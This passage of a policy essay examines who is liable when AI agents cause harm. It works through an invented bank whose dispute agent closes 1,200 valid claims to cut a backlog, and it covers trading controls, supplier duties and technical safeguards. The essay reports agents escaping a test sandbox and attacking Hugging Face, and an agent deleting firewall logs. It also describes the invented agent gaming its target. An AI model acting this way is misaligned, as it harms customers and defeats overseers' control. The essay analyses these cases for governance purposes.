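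The exception depends on the buyer's knowledge, so it works badly when two programs deal with each other. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had led B2C2's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine had reversed the trades. The court ruled for B2C2. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, it examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, because the deterministic program did only what the programmer had written. That method will be harder to apply to an AI agent, because its makers did not write its decisions in advance.

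Agency law can also hold a firm responsible, because it binds a principal to what an agent does within its authority, including authority that the principal only appears to have given. Apparent authority would help the bank's customers, who can't see the agent's internal permissions and reasonably assume that it may settle their claims. But Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* questions whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, since it has no legal personality. This doubt remains an obstacle to vicarious liability, but it matters less in contract, where a court can treat the software as the bank's own means of communicating, as Lord Denning treated the ticket machine.

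The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how existing law applies to new technology, addressed this problem in a draft statement in January 2026. The draft covers the private law of England and Wales, and under it a claimant still has to identify a person or company whose own conduct gives rise to liability. The taskforce's statements aren't binding, but they can influence courts. For example, the High Court adopted its reasoning on cryptoassets within weeks of its 2019 statement.

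Some wrongs also depend on intention. If a clerk tells a customer that a claim is past the deadline, knowing that it isn't, that may be fraud. If an AI agent writes the same sentence, nobody may have known it was false. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that companies should not escape liability for this reason. They propose that courts use objective standards, either by treating the program as if it intended the ordinary consequences of what it did, or by requiring the people and companies behind it to meet a standard of reasonable conduct. Judges already apply such standards in negligence cases and when interpreting contracts, so the proposal does not require a new kind of legal person.

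Ayres and Balkin's approach would still change the law in areas where liability now depends on what someone actually knew or meant. And "reasonable conduct" again raises the question of which risks a firm should have anticipated. The bank in the invented example would probably be liable under this approach, since leaving an agent to close claims unsupervised all weekend looks unreasonable by any standard. Liability would be much less certain for a bank that had capped closures and sampled the files but still missed a flaw in the model.

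### The precedent of algorithmic trading

For decades, financial firms have let machines act without human approval. A trading algorithm sets the timing, price and quantity of orders too fast for a person to check each one. Regulators made the firm responsible for the algorithm's actions and required it to limit what the algorithm could do.

Knight Capital shows why the limits matter. On 1 August 2012 the firm, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market and missed the eighth. On that server, a setting that the new code used for another purpose activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders to the market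 without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades covering some 397 million shares. Staff trying to stop it made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers.

Hardly anyone could have predicted that sequence, but the SEC didn't have to show that Knight should have. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to maintain controls reasonably designed to block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. It paid a $12 million penalty, which was far smaller than its trading loss. Within months, it agreed to a merger.

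More detailed EU rules took effect in 2018, and the UK kept them when it left the Union. They require firms to test algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Most of these controls have an obvious counterpart for the bank's dispute agent.

| Control on a trading algorithm | What it prevents | Counterpart for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
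| Maximum value or volume of an order | A single huge mistake | A limit on the value of any claim the agent may close |
| Limit on repeated orders | A small mistake made thousands of times | A daily cap on closures, after which the agent stops |
| Kill switch | Further damage once someone notices | A command that suspends the agent and freezes its pending decisions |
| Real-time alerts | Hours of unnoticed failure | A warning to staff when the share of claims closed jumps |

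A cap of 50 closures a day, the counterpart to the limit on repeated orders, would have limited the agent to 100 closed claims over the weekend and spared most of the 1,200 customers.

Even well-established controls can let errors through. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion, but the other $189 billion passed to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had relied on warnings the trader could override where a hard block was needed. The bank might repeat that mistake by letting a busy manager dismiss the alert about closures.

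Algorithmic trading is a limited precedent for two reasons. First, software can instantly compare an order's price and quantity with a limit, whereas deciding whether a card claim is valid takes judgement. A cap can limit the number of bad decisions but can't identify them. Second, trading is weak support for the claim that general law is enough, because the SEC and EU legislators added detailed rules for automated trading to firms' general duties. Nobody has written equivalent rules for agents that settle disputes. Trading is good evidence that a firm can remain responsible for a machine without approving each step, but it is also evidence that regulators had to tell firms which controls to install.

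### How outcome duties soften

Reed and colleagues argue that outcome duties weaken in practice towards duties of due diligence because of how regulators enforce them. Enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the regulator's guidance will only have to correct the failure for the future. The guidance mainly requires a sound system for managing risk. No such system prevents every failure, so the regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. The ICO, for example, says it will use its stronger powers as problems grow more frequent or severe, though it can use them immediately in serious cases.

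The CMA's guidance contains both standards. It warns businesses that they will "ultimately" be responsible if an agent does something illegal. But it also says a business may break the law if it doesn't take "appropriate steps" to train an agent, check that a supplier has done so, or act quickly on problems. A business could reasonably conclude that taking these steps will protect it from liability.

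The law itself softens firms' responsibility in some ways. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, but the FCA judges them by what a reasonable firm would have done. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities may fine a controller under the GDPR only for an infringement it committed intentionally or negligently. A company meets that test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if no manager knew about the conduct. The ruling does not bind UK courts, but the UK GDPR also lists intention and negligence among the factors the ICO must consider when it sets a fine.

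For the invented bank, foresight would therefore matter again when the regulator set the penalty. If the bank had tested the agent, followed the guidance and reported itself on Monday morning, a regulator would probably tell it to reopen the claims, repair the agent and report back. If it had skipped the tests and discovered the closures a month later, it could expect a large fine, and a senior manager might face personal action.

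Reed and colleagues treat this as a lower standard of compliance, which confuses the penalty for a breach with the breach itself. Even if the regulator is lenient, the customer with the stolen card is owed the same refund by a diligent bank as by a careless one, and can take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints against financial firms for free. Lenient enforcement weakens deterrence, but it leaves compensation largely intact where customers have a strict legal right to it. Where their only claim is that the bank should have taken more care, a diligent bank may owe them nothing.

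### Knowing who pays does not prevent the harm

When regulators hold a bank responsible for its AI agent, they settle who must correct the agent's mistakes, but they do less to prevent harm before the correction. If the agent wrongly closes a pensioner's £400 claim, the pensioner may miss a rent payment before anyone reopens the file, and a refund two months later won't undo that.

Liability can prevent harm only by making it expensive, and the bank may not pay the full amount. Suppose the 1,200 claims averaged £150, so the bank owes £180,000. If a third of the customers never complain and the bank doesn't review the files, it pays £120,000 and keeps £60,000 that belongs to its customers. An agent that also saves the bank several salaries could look like a success. A fine would change the calculation only if the regulator learned of the closures and the fine was large enough, and the softening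 makes a large fine for a first failure less likely.

Deterrence also works only on those who can act on it. The bank can impose a cap, but it can't repair a tendency in the model, and the developer won't learn what went wrong from a bigger fine on the bank. The bank could demand information or compensation in its contract, but a small bank has little leverage over a large developer. Product liability may give some injured people a claim against the maker, but that alone gives the bank no advance warning.

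Regulators acknowledge that responsibility will sometimes be hard to trace. In a foresight paper quoted by Wiggin, the DRCF said that greater autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". The forum said in an April 2026 blog post that autonomous systems were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). These remarks are compatible with the October statement, because a regulator can be sure that autonomy is no defence and still be unsure which company owes the duty.

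Who counts as the controller is still an open question for the ICO. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator asked for evidence on this, and on agents' security and logs, alongside its October announcement. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The invented bank is fairly clearly the controller, since it decided to use customers' data to settle disputes. It is less clear who the controller is when a consumer instructs a personal agent, a developer runs it and several shops deal with it. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the application of UK consumer law to such agents "uncertain and untested".

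The regulators' case is therefore strongest where a regulated firm uses an agent with its own customers. Someone is already legally required to put the harm right, and no tribunal or regulator in the cases above accepted the agent's autonomy as an excuse. The case is weaker where the firm dealing with the customer has little influence over the agent, or where the customer supplied the agent.

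## The case for placing duties on developers and suppliers

Fining the bank and capping closures leave the model unchanged, so the next bank that buys the product faces the same risk. The developer could retrain the model, and the integrator could have built the product to require human approval for each closure.

Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to place duties on companies further up the AI supply chain, as well as on the firm using the AI. The upstream companies' duties would depend on how much they contribute to a risk, what they know about it and how well they could prevent it.

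A firm may not know about a risk in a product it has bought because the supplier keeps the risk confidential for commercial reasons or has not noticed it. The risk may also arise only when several products work together. For example, an identity-checking service might return an error code when its servers are busy, and an agent's model might treat that code as a failed check. Each product would be working as its maker intended, but the agent would reject honest customers. A duty to disclose known risks would stop suppliers from keeping them secret, but suppliers can't disclose risks that nobody has found. Finding those risks requires testing the whole system, and the integrator that assembled it is usually in the best position to do so.

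Another argument is efficiency. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that some safeguards, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better when the developer builds them into the model once than when every integrator has to add its own. They also warn that software companies have sometimes passed responsibility for managing risks to users who had little practical control over those risks.

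### Self-driving cars

Britain has already moved some responsibility from a machine's user to the company behind it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. This company will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. That person must still be fit to drive, take over when the car signals a handover with enough notice, and remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

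Interface describes the company as directly liable for driving offences, but the Act relies mainly on regulatory penalties. Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or compensate people, and withdraw its authorisation. The company can also commit a crime by concealing safety information.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation separately. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

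A similar law for the invented bank would require the integrator to get its dispute agent authorised before selling it, and to take responsibility for how the agent decides claims. The bank could use the agent only for the kinds of claims the authorisation covers, and would have to respond when the agent referred a claim to staff. An insurer would pay the 1,200 customers promptly, then argue with the bank, the integrator and the developer about who should bear the cost.

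The comparison has limits, several of which Interface acknowledges. Driving is a fairly narrow activity with an obvious danger to life, while a general-purpose agent might handle card disputes one week and hiring the next. No authority approves agents before firms use them, so a firm has to choose an agent more carefully than a passenger chooses an approved car. There is also little evidence that the British system works. Interface noted in April 2025 that self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, and the government later planned to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

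### Liability by level of autonomy

Interface proposes that courts and legislators apply the same principle to agents through its five-level autonomy scale, which runs from agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision to agents that pursue broad goals with hardly any. "Developer" here covers everyone who shapes the agent before the user gets it, including the integrator. Interface would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that an injured person wouldn't have to work out which of them had control.

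The proposal is unclear about where responsibility starts to shift. In Interface's summary, the shift begins at levels three and four, but in the main text users remain liable up to level three and liability moves away from them at levels four and five. The bank's agent is close to that boundary because it chooses its own methods but handles only one kind of work and has a payment limit. In court, the bank would argue that the agent is level four, to move liability away from itself, and the integrator would argue that it is level three.

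A firm can also change an agent's level of autonomy by changing its settings. If the bank switched off an approval step that the integrator had supplied, its agent would become more autonomous, and part of the bank's liability might pass to the integrator. Under a workable rule, liability would have to depend on who chose the level of autonomy as well as on the level itself.

The scale could still improve products, because developers would have a reason to include approval steps, spending limits and override buttons if they faced more liability for agents that work unsupervised. Interface also suggests that strict liability might suit level five, where agents have very broad access and people have few chances to intervene.

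### Contract terms that regulators require

A regulator can influence suppliers it doesn't regulate by telling the firms it does regulate what to put in their contracts. For example, Reed and colleagues explain that the FCA's outsourcing rules require a firm to ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. These rules led outsourcing companies to offer standard terms for financial firms.

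With such terms, the bank could demand the integrator's test results, and the FCA could examine the integrator's records after the bad weekend. But a contract binds only its parties, and the bank has no contract with the developer unless it buys the model directly, so the integrator would have to obtain matching promises from the developer. The rules apply to outsourcing, which means having another company perform a service the firm would otherwise perform itself. An agent that the integrator runs for the bank probably counts as outsourcing, but software that the bank buys and runs on its own computers may not.

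Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about how agents will behave, because unexpected behaviour is the main risk and nobody can price it well. A bank also can't ask for information about a danger it hasn't thought of. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on what information firms should obtain from suppliers. Suppliers would not have to provide it, but they would find it harder to refuse a small bank if every bank asked for the same documents.

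### Critical suppliers to the financial system

Financial regulators can also supervise some suppliers directly. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, which took effect in 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". A designated company must assess its resilience every year, test how it would cope with severe disruption and rehearse its response to incidents. The Bank of England and the financial regulators review the results.

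Reed and colleagues expect all the major developers to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on their models. In July 2026, they expected AI companies to be designated by the end of the year.

The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to include set terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, whether or not the service counts as outsourcing. European supervisors can also designate critical suppliers, inspect them, make recommendations and fine them for refusing to provide information. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

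Neither regime would help the invented bank's customers much. Both exist mainly to keep essential services running, and the dispute agent kept running all weekend. Twelve hundred wrongly closed claims at one bank don't threaten the financial system. The case for using these powers would be stronger if 20 banks ran agents on the same model and one update made them all reject valid claims. Each bank might see only a small rise in complaints, but a regulator with information from the developer could recognise the common cause.

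### The duty to cooperate under the EU AI Act

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that makes someone else's AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's heavier duties. To meet them, it may need information that only the original provider has. Amendments the EU adopted in June 2026 specify how the original provider must help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

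This is closer to what the bank lacked than a general duty of transparency. A tendency to take instructions too literally is a failure mode. With access for testing, the bank could have tried the instruction "cut the backlog" on old claims before the weekend.

However, the duty has two large gaps. It applies only when the new use is high-risk, and settling card disputes probably isn't, even at an EU bank. If the bank adapted the agent to assess customers' creditworthiness for loans, a use on the Act's high-risk list, it could demand help, but it would also become the provider of a high-risk system.

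The original provider can also avoid the duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. Providers could put that statement in every product manual. This would protect a supplier that sells its system only for limited purposes, but it might also protect one that knows its customers ignore the manual. In any case, firms cannot yet rely on the duty, because the same amendments postponed the Act's high-risk obligations until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

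### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving that anyone was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

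Lawyers argued for years about whether the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive covered software. Its 2024 replacement expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The only exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a developer can be liable if its model made another company's agent unsafe.

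Under the older rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than it suits an agent, which its maker may change every week. Under the new directive, a product can remain within the "manufacturer's control" after the sale, including while the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer is then liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

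Suppose a consumer uses a personal agent to tidy their online storage, and it works well in January. In March the integrator changes the model, and the agent starts deleting family photographs it mistakes for duplicates. The integrator can't defend itself by showing that the January version was sound. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also change it at any time, so it will find it hard to argue that it has lost control. A developer that released a model for anyone to download can argue this more easily, because it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

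The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. In most countries, though, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This again raises the question of what was foreseeable, but the test is what anyone could have discovered. A developer therefore can't use this defence by saying it didn't know about a weakness that researchers had already described.

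Even so, the directive would give the bank's customers almost nothing. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, which is what a customer suffers when an agent wrongly closes a £150 claim. Much of the damage that agents do in banking, shopping and administration will be purely financial. The bank can't claim either, because the directive protects only individuals. The British customers in the example couldn't use it anyway, because the UK has kept its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive.

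The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault-based law, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for a replacement. Recent incidents have widened that debate to include harm that agents cause during testing, before there is a customer firm that could be held responsible.

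### American proposals for developer liability

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers agents that go rogue, Stanciuc reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Weil argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that liability could control such agents only if the law changes. Rossini finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that gaps remain, especially for the companies that develop models.

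A draft bill in Congress, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, addresses these gaps. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of the bill in November 2026. They want it to set a minimum that states can exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

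If the invented bank were American, the liability rule might let its cardholders recover money from the developer without proving that it had been careless, provided the rule covered financial loss. The cardholders are third parties in the ordinary sense, since they had no dealings with the developer, and nobody intended the agent to close their claims. But the bill concerns frontier models, the most advanced ones, and a bank could easily run a dispute agent on a cheaper model. The integrator, which left out the approval step, might also fall outside the rule. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

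Other proposals divide liability differently. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a product, which could cover an integrator. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for states. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless another company has altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Under the bill, courts could hold developers, distributors and user firms jointly liable, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm. The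 bill would also cancel contract terms that pass a frontier developer's liability to its business customers.

Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in the RISE Act, which VentureBeat (2025) described as the first stand-alone bill to combine transparency duties with a liability shield. Developers would disclose information about a model's training and specifications in exchange for conditional protection from lawsuits. At the bank, this could produce the warning that the other bills rely on incentives to bring about, but customers might lose a claim against the company best able to correct the model. A shield might also help small developers that can't afford lawsuits. Interface notes that little conclusive evidence exists on whether liability discourages innovation, and that liability may also encourage safety research.

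### What a developer can know about later uses

Developers object that they can't foresee everything their customers will do. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that some risks appear only after an integrator combines a model with particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting.

The developer in the example could still have helped without knowing about the bank's backlog. If its tests showed that the model meets numerical targets by taking shortcuts, the developer could have warned every integrator not to give the model a target it could meet by closing cases. The integrator had designed the product for card disputes, so it knew more about the use and could have tested the product on a long queue. A sensible duty would require each company to find and report the dangers visible from its own position. The duty would also have to continue after the sale, because Gardhouse and colleagues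 expect firms to keep refining their risk management while agents are in use.

Developers can also use disclosure as a defence. A developer might publish 200 weaknesses in language too general for any bank to act on, then cite one of them after an accident. Liability for the result makes this tactic less useful, but raises the question of how much a developer should pay for harm that arose mostly from someone else's design. The Future of Life Institute's proposal of shared liability is a reasonable answer in principle. In practice, the companies would need good records of what the agent did and why, and suppliers often disclose little today.

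### Foreign suppliers and conflicting rules

Many of the largest developers are American, and Reed and colleagues warn that governments may object when other countries regulate their companies. They cite the US government's response to the British consultation *Growing up in the online world*. UK guidance on critical third parties addresses this problem by proposing cooperation with a supplier's home regulator. That works well only if the home country has similar rules, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills described above.

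Contract terms avoid much of the difficulty of regulating foreign suppliers, because the UK regulates a British bank and the foreign supplier chooses whether to accept the bank's terms. The EU goes further and applies its AI Act to any company that places a system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Both methods depend on the supplier wanting the customers. A developer might stop selling in a small country that asked for too much.

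National rules may also contradict one another. Reed and colleagues think this is manageable in finance, where regulators already coordinate internationally, but serious for online content, where countries disagree about what people may say. Duties to test, disclose and cooperate are easier to extend across borders than duties about what an agent must decide, because a developer can send the same test results to ten regulators at modest cost but can't make one agent obey ten incompatible rules. These duties would not prevent conflicting rules within the United States, where the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want states to remain free to set stricter rules.

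### Whether user firms would relax

Interface acknowledges that under its own proposal, firms that use agents could take less care in choosing and supervising them, because developers would pay for the agents' mistakes. If the principle that less control means less liability were applied mechanically, the firms that handed over the most control would get the most protection. Interface answers that user firms should keep a duty to choose agents carefully and oversee them, so that neither developers nor users escape responsibility entirely.

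Motor insurance law already contains a rule of this kind. Under the 2018 Act, an insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of a self-driving car if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was inappropriate, but it must still compensate other victims. By analogy, the bank would still have to reimburse its customers, but it could not recover the cost from the integrator if the real cause was the bank's decision to leave the agent unsupervised for a weekend.

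How much less careful firms become would depend on whether developers' new duties replace the firms' own duties or add to them. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable but exempt integrators and user firms. The bill leaves negligence law in place, so a careless bank could still be sued. Reed and colleagues' approach carries less risk, because the bank would keep all its existing duties and gain information that helps it meet them.

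## The case for building controls into agents or limiting their autonomy

Duties on the bank and its suppliers depend on people to read a test report, change a setting or pay a fine. The bank's agent closed 1,200 claims before any of those people came back to work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who only intermittently check on companies lack the tools to intervene in what an agent is doing. Some researchers and governments therefore want controls that act on the agent itself while it works. Others doubt that any control is reliable enough for the most autonomous agents, and would stop companies from building or using them.

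### Identifying an agent and recording its actions

A business that receives a request from an agent often can't tell that software sent it, or who is responsible for that software. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers, which would show the other party that it is dealing with an agent and which one. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues included identifiers in a wider set of shared systems outside the agent, like the protocols that secure web traffic. These systems would link an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents interact with others, and help detect and undo harm.

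An identifier is useful only if it is hard to forge. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. The agent proves its identity with a secret key, and other software refuses any agent missing from a register of approved agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives similar advice. It would also tie each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

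An identifier would at least let the bank separate the agent's closures from its clerks'. But it wouldn't show whether the agent was doing what its owner wanted. The cyber agencies describe an imaginary purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the records look legitimate. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are designed for a single individual and work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates further agents.

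Chan, Ezell and colleagues also proposed activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The cyber agencies warn that these logs can be enormous, repetitive and loosely structured. They also want agents to be unable to alter the logs. In another of their examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it to.

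Detailed logs can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts, who pointed out that the audit trail of a medical agent may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest giving each investigator only the records that person needs, and setting different retention periods for routine data and for evidence.

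### Restricting what an agent can do

A firm can tell an agent not to do something, or it can make the action impossible. IMDA recommends making it impossible wherever a fixed rule will work. A model may misread or ignore the sentence "do not close a claim without good evidence" in a bank's system prompt, but it can't close a claim if the bank has removed the agent's access to the command that does so.

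One of IMDA's case studies shows how narrow such permissions can be. Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them.

IMDA also suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This sensible rule would not have protected the bank's customers. A clerk with permission to close claims might get through 40 a day, so the bank never needed to write down a limit. An agent with the same permission has no such natural limit. Firms therefore need to add a limit on the rate or total to permissions designed for staff before an agent can safely inherit them.

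Restrictions can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), investigators found that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack. Those agents were advanced models in a cybersecurity test, and a dispute agent is much less likely to attack its own restrictions. Still, the incident is a reason not to rely on a single barrier, and the cyber agencies recommend several overlapping ones.

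### Undoing an agent's actions

Chan, Wei and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which void or undo what an agent has done, as banks already do with fraudulent card payments. The cyber agencies use the same word for restoring an earlier version of the agent that behaved well. Restoring an earlier version would prevent further wrongful closures at the bank but leave 1,200 claims closed.

A decision is easiest to undo before it takes effect, so the bank could have the agent mark claims for closure and hold each decision for one working day before telling the customer. On Monday, staff could cancel the whole batch. The delay helps only if someone checks the batch in time, and it must be short because the bank's legal deadline for refunding unauthorised payments keeps running.

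Without a delay, the bank needs a safe state to return to. Restoring Friday's database would reopen the 1,200 claims, but it would also erase the records of refunds the agent had correctly paid since then, and the bank might pay them twice. Instead, the bank would have to use the log to find the closures and reverse them one by one. Even then, it could not recall the rejection emails or automatically compensate for a missed rent payment. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments among irreversible actions, and warns that some changes are hard to reverse because they create obligations to others, as a contract or a sale does.

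Reversing an agent's action also shifts losses from one party to another. If a shopping agent orders the wrong sofa and the shop has already delivered it, somebody has to pay for collection. A technical system can make cancellation possible, but a law or contract has to specify who bears the cost.

### Agents that obey the law

Permissions and rollbacks limit an agent's effects without changing how it chooses what to do. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to change that as well. Under the proposal, agents in high-stakes settings would be "Law-Following AIs" that refuse illegal actions even when breaking the law would serve their users' goals. The law would impose duties directly on these agents, without necessarily making them legal persons.

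Earlier plans for law-abiding software required programmers to translate each legal rule into code, which works for a speed limit but not for "reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already reason about laws in ordinary language. Future agents might therefore find the relevant law, notice when it changes and ask for help in difficult cases.

The proposal is most persuasive when a user wants an agent to do something illegal. A company that orders its staff to destroy evidence needs them to comply, and some will refuse or report the order. An agent that obeys every instruction removes that obstacle, and building agents to refuse illegal orders would restore it.

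At the bank, nobody asked the agent to do anything illegal, and it may have classed the claims as invalid. An agent that has complete information about the refund rules can still break them if it gets the facts wrong. Information about the law would have helped only if the agent had identified the claims as valid, or had been uncertain enough to ask staff. Law-following also depends on the model's judgement, which is the part of the system that failed in this case.

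Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work The Regulatory Review also describes, would draw more on computer science than on new rules modelled on human agents. They say the technical systems around an AI agent arguably constrain it more strongly than the law has traditionally constrained human agents. Technical controls are the better starting point for the bank, because software can block unapproved closures without checking whether a claim is valid.

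### What governments have asked for

No government has yet turned these ideas into a general legal requirement. Singapore's framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, though organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The cyber agencies' document is advice, and both are mainly for organisations that build or use agents, so a bank could follow them without waiting for a new law.

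The most detailed legislative proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. It would require platforms to give these agents access on fair terms and the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

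A June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) contains versions of several controls that researchers have proposed:

- **Permissions.** A user's authorisation must be limited in scope and easy to revoke. An agent may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific consent.
- **Records.** An agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.
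- **Identity.** The US standards agency, NIST, must identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for communicating a revocation immediately.

Providers could not use their terms of service to escape these duties, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. That would matter for agents because they can repeat one small error across thousands of accounts.

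The draft bill also has weaknesses. Its record-keeping duty excludes records the user has told the agent to delete, which protects privacy but could remove evidence that a shop or another consumer needs. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't allocate losses when an agent acts without authority. For example, if someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than they expected, the bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should pay.

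The bill would not cover the bank's dispute agent, because it works for the bank. It might cover a cardholder's own agent that filed a dispute through the bank's website, if the site had more than 50 million American customers. That agent would have to keep a record of what it submitted, but it couldn't make the bank decide the claim properly.

### Autonomy that some would withhold

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They see the worst dangers where an agent's freedom of action lets one error lead to many others. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people set in advance, and they instead support partially autonomous agents that leave people in control.

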